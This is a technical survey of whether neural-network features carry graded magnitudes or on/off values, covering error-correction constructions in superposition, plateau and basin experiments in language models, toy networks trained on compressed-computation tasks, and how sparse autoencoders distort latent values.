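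Applying a threshold after a soft AND avoids this conversion. The minimum is at least a if both features are present and 0 otherwise, so a cut-off of a/2 separates the two cases for any positive a. The product also works, but it can be as small as a² when both features are present, so it needs a more precise readout. With a = 0.1, the gap is 0.01 for the product and 0.1 for the minimum. The Łukasiewicz AND cannot avoid the factor-of-two condition, because it depends only on the sum.

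If a network needs to know how strong x is, but only whether y is present, it can convert y alone. Let p be 1 if y is present and 0 if it is absent. A single neuron can then compute

ReLU(x − M(1 − p))

This equals x when y is present and 0 when it is absent, for every x between 0 and M. In the praise and food example, the output would match the strength of the praise, however strongly the text is about food.

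## Can graded values survive many layers of computation?

A deep network passes each layer's errors on to the next, so errors that are harmless in one layer can add up. Suppose every layer adds an independent error of typical size 0.01 and multiplies the errors it receives by some gain. With a gain of 1/2, the typical total error never exceeds 0.012. With a gain of 1, it grows with the square root of the number of layers and reaches 0.045 after 20 layers. With a gain of 2, it roughly doubles at each layer and passes 0.5 at the seventh.

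Superposition tends to push the gain above 1. Suppose each of m features connects at random to a share p of the d neurons, and a later readout averages those neurons. Each neuron adds up the readout errors of about mp features, which multiplies the typical error by √(mp) if the errors have random signs. Averaging over dp neurons then divides it by √(dp). The net gain is √(m/d) for any p, so it exceeds 1 whenever there are more features than neurons. Hänni and colleagues warn that errors could grow exponentially if a network simply stacked their AND layers.

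### Rounding on/off values

Hänni and colleagues prevent this growth by placing an error-correction layer between successive AND layers. Its basic component is a clip, the two-ReLU ramp that can also convert inputs to 0 or 1 before an AND:

clip(x) = 3 [ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

The clip sends everything below 1/3 to 0 and everything above 2/3 to 1.

| Input | After one clip | After two | After three |
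|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Graded values do not survive many layers of computation, because repeated clipping drives every value except exactly 0.5 to 0 or 1. Clipping restores an on/off value exactly if its error is below 1/3.

A single ReLU cannot do the same job. ReLU(2x − 1) leaves 0 and 1 unchanged and removes small errors from absent features, but it doubles the errors of present ones. A value of 0.95 becomes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 over five layers.

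Giving every feature its own clip would take 2m neurons, which defeats the purpose of superposition. The correction layer therefore shares its rounding units between features:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(d/k) units, with a random plus or minus sign for each unit in the set.
2. The layer reads all m features and adds each readout, with its sign, to every unit in that feature's set. Without errors, every unit's total would be a whole number, because an active feature contributes 1 or −1 and an absent one contributes 0.
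3. Each unit rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. This takes a staircase of four clips, or eight ReLUs, and works if the error in the total is below 1/3.
4. To read a feature, the next layer averages the units in its set after undoing the signs.

The units then hold the values they would have had without any input error. Some interference remains, because active features still share a few units. But if the rounding worked, the new readout error is about √(k/d) however large the old one was, so errors no longer build up.

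The rounding also determines how wide the network must be. Each unit receives readouts from about m/√(dk) features. If each readout has an error of about 1/√d and k is fixed, the errors in a unit sum to about √m/d^(3/4). This sum stays small only if m is at most of order d^(3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the width d must be at least of order m^(2/3). Hänni and colleagues include the dependence on k and give a width of order m^(2/3)k². A network of this width, with two layers per circuit step, can run on/off circuits whose depth is any fixed power of m. It succeeds on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep at most k features active at every step.

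This guarantee is asymptotic, and the layer may need to be very wide before the guarantee helps. For example, with ten active features and three times as many features as units, the typical error in a unit's total is about 0.31 in a layer of 10,000 units, so more than a quarter of the units miss the flat parts of the staircase. With a million units, the error is about 0.10, and fewer than one in a thousand miss.

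### Why a continuum resists correction

Suppose that a feature can take any value in an interval, and that a correction function C should bring every slightly wrong value closer to the true one. For every true value t and every small error e, this means

|C(t + e) − t| ≤ s|e|, for some s below 1

Setting e to 0 gives C(t) = t for every value t in the interval, so C is the identity there. But t + e is also in the interval, so C returns t + e and the error is still e. Therefore no map can shrink errors around every value in the interval.

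Even if C is allowed to change values that were already correct, it cannot reduce the worst-case error. If errors can be as large as 0.1, a reading of 0.5 may come from a true value of 0.4 or 0.6, and any output is at least 0.1 away from one of them. On/off features avoid this problem because only one allowed value lies within 0.1 of the reading.

A function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1, so it can shrink errors in some places only by enlarging them in others. The clip, for example, has slope 0 in the outer thirds of that interval and slope 3 in the middle third.

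A network can still reduce the error if it has more information about the value. For example, averaging R copies with independent errors divides the typical error by √R. However, the copies take up width, and later layers cannot remove the error that remains in the average.

Graded values need more width in deeper networks. At a gain of 1, the squared error grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the squared cross-talk that each layer adds is inversely proportional to the width. With 30 active features, magnitudes uniform between 0 and 1 and 1,000 dimensions, each layer adds an error of about 0.1. After 16 layers the total is about 0.4, which is a larger error than always guessing 0.5 would give. Keeping the total at 0.1 would take about 16,000 dimensions. An on/off network that corrects its values after each layer doesn't need this extra width, though it does need a slightly larger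 margin to keep failures rare as depth increases.

### What correction can still remove

The impossibility argument does not cover absent features, because 0 can be an isolated value if active magnitudes stay well above it. Two ReLUs are enough to filter small leaks:

F(x) = 2 ReLU(x − θ) − ReLU(x − 2θ)

This filter returns 0 below θ and x above 2θ, and rises steeply in between. With θ = 0.1, a leak of 0.08 becomes 0 and a magnitude of 0.63 stays at 0.63, whereas a single ReLU with the same threshold would reduce it to 0.53. If no error exceeds θ and every active magnitude is at least 3θ, the filter sets all absent features to 0 and leaves the active ones unchanged, including their errors.

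Filtering out leaks removes most of the gain, because absent features far outnumber active ones. Without the absent features' errors, each neuron sums errors from about kp features instead of mp. The active features then contribute a gain of only about √(k/d) to each other, and each keeps its own error at a gain of 1. Hänni and colleagues suggest a similar noise filter for sparse autoencoders, one that sets small values to 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged.

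A network can also correct active values if it restricts them to a few well-spaced levels. With n evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1, a staircase of n − 1 clips restores any value whose error is less than a third of the gap between levels. If errors can be as large as δ, the network can use at most about 1 + 1/(3δ) levels, so seven when δ = 0.05.

| Levels | Gap | Largest error removed | ReLUs per value | Width relative to on/off |
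|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 8 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 30 | 225 |

The last column assumes that total feature strength stays the same, so cutting the cross-talk by a factor of n − 1 takes (n − 1)² times the width. A finer staircase also makes the width condition for the shared correction layer stricter, and the calculation behind that condition then limits m to about d^(3/2)/(n − 1)². Hänni and colleagues do not work out this case.

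Several on/off features can encode the same levels with less width. Four of them can record 16 levels as binary digits. This at most quadruples the number of active features and the width needed for a linear readout, instead of multiplying the width by 225. A weighted sum of the digits still gives the strength. But computing with such values is harder because, for instance, adding two of them requires carrying digits.

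### Continuous values behind on/off switches

A series of informal research notes proposes a mixed design that corrects only the on/off part of a computation. The design compresses T small circuits, each with c neurons per layer, into one network with d neurons per layer, where d is less than Tc. Only k circuits are active on any input. Each circuit is either on or off, but the values inside it can be continuous.

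The first sketch of this design was based on a wrong calculation of how noise passes through several layers, and the noise would have grown out of control. An inactive circuit's activations are 0, but its weights remain in the network, so noise can travel along them. If noise could pass through every neuron, it would grow by a factor of about √(Tc/d) per layer. This is the same gain as the earlier √(m/d), with circuit neurons in place of features.

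The corrected design copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network and averages the copies to read its value back. Each circuit neuron shares at most one of its copies with any one other circuit. A new random arrangement at each layer keeps the same circuits from interfering repeatedly. The design also requires that inactive circuits not respond to small inputs, so neurons that serve only inactive circuits stay off and block the noise.

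Three kinds of error can arise:

- **Overlap.** Active circuits leak into the circuits whose neurons they share, causing a typical error of √(kc/d).
- **Propagation.** In the next layer, the leaks in inactive circuits flow back into active ones. About T circuits each hold a squared error of kc/d and pass on a fraction c/d of it, which makes kTc²/d² in total.
- **Switching.** Interference can turn a neuron on or off when it should not be. This adds nothing beyond what the estimates of the other two errors already include.

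Error propagated from earlier layers first appears at the second layer and dominates from then on when T is large. At layer l, the typical error of an active circuit is about √((l − 1)kTc²/d²), while the error of an inactive circuit does not accumulate. Active values therefore drift, as expected from the impossibility argument, but the switches keep the gain near 1.

For every circuit to work on every input, T can be at most about d²/(k²c²), ignoring logarithmic factors and the effect of depth. Counting parameters leads to a similar limit, since each circuit has c² weights per layer and the large network has d². Storing features without computing on them takes far less width, because the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with d.

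### A test with rotations

The same researchers tested the design by setting the weights of a network by hand. Each circuit holds a point in the plane, at most 1 from the origin, and rotates it by a fixed angle at every layer. An on/off indicator α records whether the circuit is active. If u is a coordinate of the rotated point, the circuit computes

ReLU(u + 2α − 1) − α

When α is 1, the ReLU receives u + 1, which is never negative, so the result is exactly u. When α is 0, the point should be at the origin, and the ReLU removes any noise smaller than 1. A plain rotation would not remove this noise, because it keeps errors the same size.

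The indicator has its own clip, ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5), which removes errors of up to 0.25. Each circuit therefore has four neurons, two for the point and two for the indicator.

The main test put 557 circuits, which had 2,228 neurons in total, into layers of 1,000 neurons each, using six copies of each circuit neuron. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average position.

| Active circuits | Rotations for which the average circuit beat guessing | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
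|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 5 | 0 |

The researchers' formula had predicted a mean squared error of only about 0.03 after five rotations with one active circuit, but its assumption that inactive circuits stay off failed. Sharing neurons with one active circuit shifts an inactive circuit's indicator by about 1/6, which the clip removes. Sharing neurons with two active circuits can shift it by 1/3, which is too large for the clip to remove. The indicator then starts to switch on the inactive circuit's neurons, which let through more noise and disturb other indicators. The researchers call this cascade a seizure.

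The design worked as predicted when T(c/d)² was below about 0.004, compared with 0.009 in the main test. At a width of 1,000, this limit allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the limit stays the same in larger networks, a width of 10,000 would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as without sharing.

Dedicated correction layers might keep the indicators stable for longer, though the researchers did not build any. They note that such layers could correct the rotating points only if the network restricted those points to a fixed set of angles.

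### Signs of correction in language models

If language models correct errors, small changes to their activations should have little effect on later layers. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for this effect in the small version of GPT-2, an early language model. They rotated an activation from an early layer in a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, but there was no such plateau for randomly generated activations.

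This result fits graded features as well as on/off ones. A random rotation adds a little to many absent features, and a filter that removes small values would remove these additions without rounding the values of active features. At 40 degrees, the rotation also shrinks the original activation's contribution to about 77% of its size, which the model tolerated too. But all active features shrink by the same factor, so a model that relies on their relative strengths could also produce a plateau.

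Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to changes towards another real activation than to random changes, as we would expect if a mechanism protects feature directions. This second result has not held up well. Lee (2024) found that the random directions used for comparison were flawed because constructing them involved subtracting the original activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better baseline, and Heimersheim later added a note that the flaw might explain much of the difference.

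One reader of the 2024 report objected that a model that behaves correctly and represents features linearly would show both effects even without superposition. Heimersheim replied that the results still seemed to require some form of error correction, though not necessarily the kind superposition theory predicts.

Later work clarified where plateaus occur. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found stable regions much larger than the regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear, so the plateaus are not simply flat pieces of individual ReLUs. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations from the units of a sparse autoencoder and found no plateaus around them. A mechanism that corrects individual features should have produced plateaus there too, if those units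 were the model's true features and the artificial activations combined them realistically. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes plateaus when moving gradually from one input's activation to another's, with little change for most of the way and then a sudden jump.

A more specific test asks whether models respond differently to feature directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards pairs of directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded where each plateau ended. They rescaled the results so that each direction alone reached the edge at 1, and fitted the curve

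|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of a change matters, so an even mixture of two directions reaches the edge at the same distance as either direction alone. If each feature has its own threshold, p is larger, and a mixture reaches the edge at a greater distance.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for directions that distinguish concepts such as gender, wealth or programming language, and 2.02 for random directions. Five other models also gave values above 2 for the concept directions. The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture goes only about 5% further than a single direction, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect estimates of the feature directions reduce p. They support this with a toy network from Vaintrob's *A tale of three theories* (2026), which removes noise from on/off features.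 In that network, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, but only 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

The toy network's features were all on/off, so it doesn't show how graded features would behave in this test. A filter that removes small leaks but preserves larger values also gives each feature a threshold, so it could produce a p above 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider other explanations, including a general robustness learned in training and a mechanism that returns activations to the surface where natural ones lie. In preliminary work, they also found that directions chosen to maximise p do not necessarily behave like features.

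Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give the strongest hint of on/off behaviour in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They moved activations around circles, keeping each activation's length constant, and measured how fast the output of a few layers changed. Natural activations lay in separate basins where the output changed slowly, divided by barriers where it changed rapidly. Artificial activations with similar statistics usually shared one basin. In a Llama model, English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin, and moving an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one usually made the model continue in Chinese.

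Finlayson and colleagues then used the basins to decide how far to push each activation. On English text from outside the tuning data, aiming for the lowest point of the next basin made the most likely next token Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best push of a fixed size. This modest gain suggests that the basins affect what the model does and are not just a pattern in its geometry.

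Two basins separated by a barrier resemble the two flat parts of a clipping function. But within a basin, the layers compress differences relative to the surrounding regions and may not erase them. Finlayson and colleagues expect that very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, may form a continuous surface. A graded value could survive as a position on this surface even if the model corrects larger deviations.

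## What do small trained networks do with graded values?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so plateaus and basins are only indirect evidence about magnitudes. Small networks trained on synthetic data avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the features, their values and the function the network has to learn.

### Absolute values on shared neurons

In the oldest of these experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values. The inputs were sparse, with active values drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a ReLU on each output, and it was trained to minimise a weighted squared error. With three features and six neurons, it learned an exact solution. For each feature, one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another ReLU(−x), and their sum is |x| at every magnitude.

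With 100 features and 40 neurons, the same solution would cover only 20 features. Elhage and colleagues weighted each feature in the loss at 0.8 times the one before it, and varied how often features were active. When features were active often, each neuron served a single feature. When features were rarely active, they shared neurons. At intermediate frequencies, the neurons for the most important features stayed dedicated, while many others combined a large weight on one feature with small weights on several more. The strongest activations of such a mixed neuron nearly all come from its main feature. A weak activation could come from the main feature at a low magnitude or from a minor one at a high magnitude.

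Elhage and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism, which they call asymmetric superposition. In their illustration, a neuron reads feature 1 with weight 2 and feature 2 with weight −1/2, and writes to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. A feature that is active alone comes out at the right strength, but the interference is unequal. Feature 1 at 0.5 adds 2 to the output for feature 2, while feature 2 at −0.5 adds only 0.125 to the output for feature 1. Another neuron strongly inhibits the output for feature 2 whenever feature 1 would interfere with it, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into 0. Both the interference and the inhibition grow in proportion to feature 1, so the correction works at every magnitude without a fixed threshold.

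The experiment does not measure how much the network gains by sharing neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that losses at different sparsities are not comparable, because each sparsity is a different task.

### One hundred ReLUs from 50 neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a task with a clear baseline in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their compressed-computation model receives 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and must output x + ReLU(x) for each, using 50 ReLU neurons. A residual connection supplies the x by carrying the input past the neurons unchanged.

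A network that gave each neuron its own feature would compute 50 of the 100 ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its feature is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 features alike, as if it computed every ReLU on shared neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this gain to a side effect of the residual connection. The model stores its inputs along random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivers each x_i with small amounts of the other inputs mixed in. The neurons have to correct this, which makes their actual target

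ReLU(x_i) + Σ_j M_ij x_j

The mixing matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed, and its entries have a typical size of about 0.03.

*Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition*, a longer write-up of the study, describes several tests of this explanation. The researchers trained a single hidden layer directly on the target above, which let them vary M. They trained each network on 10,000 batches of 2,048 inputs.

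- Without mixing, no network trained on sparse inputs beat the baseline.
- With a random symmetric M in place of the original one, the loss was almost the same as in the model of Braun and colleagues.
- As the entries of M grew from 0, the loss at first fell almost in a straight line. For large entries it rose again.
- When the researchers trained a network with mixing and then continued without it, the loss immediately jumped to the baseline or above.

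The last result is evidence against a suggestion by Braun and colleagues that the residual connection only helps training find a good solution. If that were all it did, the solution should have kept its advantage after the mixing stopped.

The write-up leaves the mechanism partly unexplained, but a rough calculation accounts for most of the gain. Suppose that one feature is active, at value v, and that no input weight is negative, which is nearly true of the trained network. A negative v then leaves every neuron at 0. For a positive v, the network acts as a linear map through 50 dimensions, and this map has to approximate the identity plus M. Without mixing, all directions in the 100-dimensional space of features count equally, so any 50 of them capture half of the target. The loss is then 0.083, whether the network serves 50 features fully or all 100 at half strength. With mixing, the target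 is larger along some directions than others, and the network can keep the 50 largest. For a random symmetric M with entries of typical size σ, the loss is roughly

(0.5 − 8.5σ + 150σ²)/6

This falls linearly at first, reaches a minimum of 0.063 near σ = 0.028, and then rises, as in the experiments. It also fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons' directions concentrate in the space of the top 50 eigenvectors of M, the directions where mixing adds most to the target.

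The network gained its advantage mainly on the linear mixing term, an unintended part of the task. The loss of 0.06 is therefore not evidence that 50 neurons computed 100 nonlinear functions of graded inputs.

### The same task with a different loss

By the same calculation, a network that ignores half of the features has the same squared error as one that outputs all of them at half strength, so squared error does not favour sharing neurons on this task. Raising errors to the fourth power does favour sharing, because it penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. If the 50 directions cover all features evenly, the fourth-power loss is about one eighth of the loss from ignoring half of them.

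One reader of the *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition* write-up similarly thought that computation in superposition does many things at low precision, so it scores badly when the labels are continuous and the loss is squared error. The reader suggested using more discrete labels, a loss that penalizes outliers more, or a computation with several steps.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss from squared error to the fourth power of the error. They also removed the residual connection, which removed the mixing, but kept the 50 neurons and the 100 inputs between −1 and 1. Each input was active with a probability of 2%, and training ran for 100,000 steps with batches of 8,192. The network trained with squared error again computed half of the ReLUs perfectly and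 ignored the rest, while the one trained with the fourth power computed all 100 about equally well. The latter's loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of the ReLUs. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features.

In the fourth-power network, each feature excites five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and slightly inhibits all the others. The excited neurons are the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share only about 0.55 neurons on average, so most pairs of features barely interfere. Networks built by hand from similar codewords, with three adjustable numbers, came within about 12% of the trained network's loss.

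Which neurons are active identifies the feature, and how strongly they activate encodes its magnitude. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the first claim by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's codeword of the same length. The strongest output was then always the second feature's. When they varied one input at a time to test the second claim, the output was a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81, so an input of 0.5 gave about 0.41.

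The lower slope reduces leakage into the outputs of absent features, as shrinking a linear readout does, and preserves the ratios between magnitudes.

### On/off inputs and dense AND circuits

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained networks on the universal AND task with on/off inputs. Exactly three of the 100 inputs were active at a time. In the standard setting, a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons fed a linear readout with one output for every pair of inputs. Most pairs have no active input, so Newgas weighted the loss to give the groups of pairs with zero, one and two active inputs equal total influence. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

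The trained circuit was dense, meaning that every neuron had a substantial weight on every input and contributed to every output. It was dense even when there were as many neurons as pairs, enough for a network to compute every AND exactly by giving each pair its own neuron. In the main construction of Hänni and colleagues, by contrast, each neuron of a wide layer connects to only a small share of the inputs.

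Newgas estimates that the variance of the readout error is of order k²/d for the dense circuit and k/(√d log² m) for the sparse one, where k is the number of active features. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate if k grows more slowly than √d/log² m. Each neuron in the dense circuit receives more interference, but the readout can average over many more neurons. Weight decay also favours dense circuits, because it penalises many small weights less than a few large ones.

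The experiment is a weak test of the sparse construction, which is designed for very wide layers. With m = 100 features and d = 1,000 neurons, the construction's formula for the probability of a connection, log² m/√d, gives 1.4 using base-2 logarithms. This is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so the construction is not sparse at this size, and a trained network could hardly have reproduced it.

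Dense circuits also had limits. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce poorer solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. Some networks output about 0.4 for each active input in the pair instead of computing AND. In others, the first layer stayed at its random starting weights and only the readout changed during training.

The table compares the networks trained on clean labels.

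| Inputs | Target | Neurons | Loss | Learned solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, between −1 and 1 | ReLU of each input | 50 | Squared error | Half of the features exact, half ignored |
| 100, between −1 and 1 | ReLU of each input | 50 | Fourth power | All features, on small sets of shared neurons |
| 100, either 0 or 1 | AND of each pair | 1,000 | Weighted squared error | All pairs, on all neurons |

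Neurons in the fourth-power network shared work even though its inputs were just as graded, so graded inputs do not by themselves prevent sharing. Comparing only the two squared-error networks could suggest that they do.

Besides using on/off inputs, the AND experiment had a different target, more neurons, weight decay and a weighted loss, so the comparison does not show that on/off inputs make sharing easier. The target alone could explain much of the difference. One neuron can compute the ReLU of one feature exactly, so a network with 50 neurons can get half of its outputs right without sharing. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 neurons would cover about a fifth of the 4,950 ANDs, and the weighted loss penalizes every missed AND heavily.

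A direct test would be to train the AND network on graded inputs, with a soft AND as the target, and change nothing else. The matching test for the ReLU task, training on inputs of only 0 and 1, would be useless because ReLU leaves those values unchanged.

### Graded inputs with on/off outputs, and the reverse

Whether a network keeps magnitudes also depends on what it has to output. Gibson's experiment in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) used sparse, continuous inputs, as the fourth-power network did, but the correct output was a fixed value for every active input, whatever its magnitude.

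A small ReLU network trained on this task also gave each input a sparse binary code. Gibson compares this scheme to a Bloom filter, a data structure that assigns each item a few cells and switches on the cells of every item it stores. An item counts as present if all its cells are on. The network's hidden layer approximately computes which cells are on, and the outputs are a linear readout of that layer. Gibson cautions that the mechanism is not yet fully explained.

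Two networks can therefore have similar binary codes even though one preserves magnitude and the other discards it. Binary weights show which neurons a feature uses, but the feature itself may still be graded.

On/off inputs can also produce graded values inside a network. *Computation in Superposition* describes a network with six hidden neurons trained to recognise the names of eight athletes. Each first name and each last name was an on/off input, and the correct output was 1 only if both names belonged to the same athlete.

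A couple of the neurons detected matching names much as the shared-neuron AND layer does. Others worked in pairs and used a graded score. Every first name had its own score, and the matching last name had the opposite score. If "Babe" is +1, "Ruth" −1, "Peyton" +2 and "Manning" −2, then "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" each add up to 0, but "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in each pair computed the ReLU of the total and the other computed the ReLU of its negative, so any mismatch activated one of them, which counted as evidence against the name.

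The researchers showed that two such neurons can handle any number of names on their own, provided no first or last name appears in more than one pair. The names differ only in magnitude along a single line, so they do not need separate directions.

However, the scheme requires precise values. With 1,000 athletes and scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring scores are 0.002 apart, so the network would have to distinguish a total of 0.002 from 0. Even with few names, random changes of about 10% to each parameter reduced the two-neuron network's accuracy. The score also records only whether the names match, so a later layer could not use it to look up facts about the athlete.

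### Order encoded in relative magnitudes

Relative magnitudes can also encode a relation between two features. *Order by Scale* (2025) demonstrates this in an attention-only transformer, a language-model architecture without the usual layers of neurons. In a controlled task that depends on the order of two items, the model represented the pair as a weighted sum of their vectors:

h = a w_A + b w_B

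If the first item gets the larger weight, "A then B" might become 0.7 w_A + 0.3 w_B, and "B then A" would become 0.3 w_A + 0.7 w_B. Both contain the same two features, so only their relative magnitudes encode the order.

Theorists had predicted that networks would mark order with directions instead, for example by applying a different matrix to the vector in each position. "A in first position" and "A in second position" would then be separate features that could each be on/off. *Order by Scale* presents its result as a challenge to the common view that transformer features are binary and independent.

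A linear readout can recover the order from the weighted sum. For vectors of length 1, the dot product of h with w_A − w_B is

(a − b)(1 − w_A · w_B)

The sign shows which item has the larger weight. Overlap between the two directions shrinks this value but cannot reverse its sign, although interference from other features could. Normalisation layers also preserve the sign. A code based on absolute magnitudes, which earlier work found in recurrent networks, would lack this protection.

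The order of two items is one bit of information, so two non-zero magnitudes would be enough to encode it. The result rules out a description based only on which features are present, but it does not show that the model needs a continuous range of values.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) tests whether sparse autoencoders trained on a toy transformer's activations can recover this kind of code. The transformer copies ordered pairs and represents their order through relative magnitudes. An autoencoder's units are called latents, and researchers often interpret a latent by collecting the inputs that activate it.

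In one autoencoder, the value of a single latent tracked how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. The correlation was 0.807, which corresponds to about 65% of the variance in that difference. For 98% of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value.

The researchers then scaled the latent's value and looked for changes in the output order. Scaling swapped the order of 49.8% of all outputs, or 77.8% of those for which the latent was active. Scaling cannot change a latent that is 0, so these figures imply that the latent was active for about 64% of outputs. The model's output therefore depends on the latent's strength, although about 22% of the outputs with an active latent kept their order.

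An on/off record would miss this dependence. If the latent has a value of 0.9 for one order and 0.3 for the other, the record would contain a 1 for both, so no later analysis of it could tell the orders apart. Binarisation, which researchers have also tried on language models, forces a latent to one of two levels. It would replace both values with the same number, and the rebuilt activations would lose this latent's information about the order. Someone who collected the inputs that activate the latent would find both orders among them and might conclude that the latent has nothing to do with order.

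## How graded are the features of real language models?

Most measurements of feature magnitude in language models trained on ordinary text come from sparse autoencoders, and researchers describe them in different ways. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, treat a latent's value as a measure of how strongly a concept is present in an input, which assumes that features are graded. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, which fits on/off features.

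### How autoencoders distort magnitudes

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector h by a sum ĥ of learned directions, each multiplied by the value of one latent. In the standard design, the value f̂_i of latent i comes from a linear readout of h followed by a ReLU. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f̂_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of all latent values and pushes most of them to 0. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses this penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024.

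The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be active. If one feature is present at magnitude t, and the autoencoder has found its direction, a latent value of f̂ gives a loss of (t − f̂)² + λf̂. This loss is minimized at f̂ = t − λ/2, or at 0 if t is below λ/2. Strong values shrink and weak ones become 0, as with a negative bias in the toy models' readout.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this underestimation shrinkage. They point out that the encoder has two jobs, detecting which features are active and estimating their strengths, and that only the first needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated autoencoder therefore computes two numbers for each latent:

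f̂_i = ReLU(strength_i) if gate_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values, not to the strengths. Switching a latent on or off is an abrupt step, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. An extra loss term therefore trains the gates by requiring that their positive values also give a good reconstruction.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage by comparing the overall length of the reconstructions with the length an unbiased autoencoder would produce. In a one-layer model and in Pythia-2.8B, the gated reconstructions had about the right length, while the standard ones were too short, especially when the penalty was strong. The gated version also needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Scaling up a standard autoencoder's values after training worked less well, because the penalty can also distort the directions the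 autoencoder learns. However, the overall length can be correct even when individual latents have the wrong values.

The two parts of the gated design share the same weights apart from a scale and a bias, so each latent is equivalent to a single readout that is set to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold θ. If θ is positive, a histogram of the latent's values has a gap between 0 and θ, even if the true magnitudes fill that range. A third design, TopK, keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so a latent of a given strength can be kept on an input with few strong features and set to 0 on an input with many.

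Interference distorts in the other direction, making on/off features look graded. In the earlier example of 30 on/off features active in 1,000 dimensions, the readouts of an active feature would mostly lie between 0.66 and 1.34. A broad histogram of readouts is therefore weak evidence that the feature is graded.

A latent can also mix several features. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. In an autoencoder with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to both mathematical transforms and questions about robots from the Transformers franchise. The largest autoencoder had separate latents for the two topics. If both topics were on/off features that overlapped with the mixed latent by different amounts, the mixed latent would have a different typical value for each topic.

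### What weak activations mean

Looking only at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly can be misleading. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a latent from the small language model SmolLM2-135M. It fires inside Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range, but on many kinds of text unrelated to code in the lowest 30%.

According to *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), the tokens that activate a neuron strongly are more alike in meaning than those that activate it weakly. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) ignores activations below a chosen threshold when identifying interpretable latents. Raising the threshold leaves fewer latents, but they are easier to interpret.

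Weak activations may be mostly interference, or traces of other features mixed into the latent. If so, treating the latent as on/off with a suitable threshold would lose little. Weak activations may instead carry information that the model's activations really contain, perhaps including low degrees of the same concept. An on/off code would then have to discard this information or spread it over additional latents.

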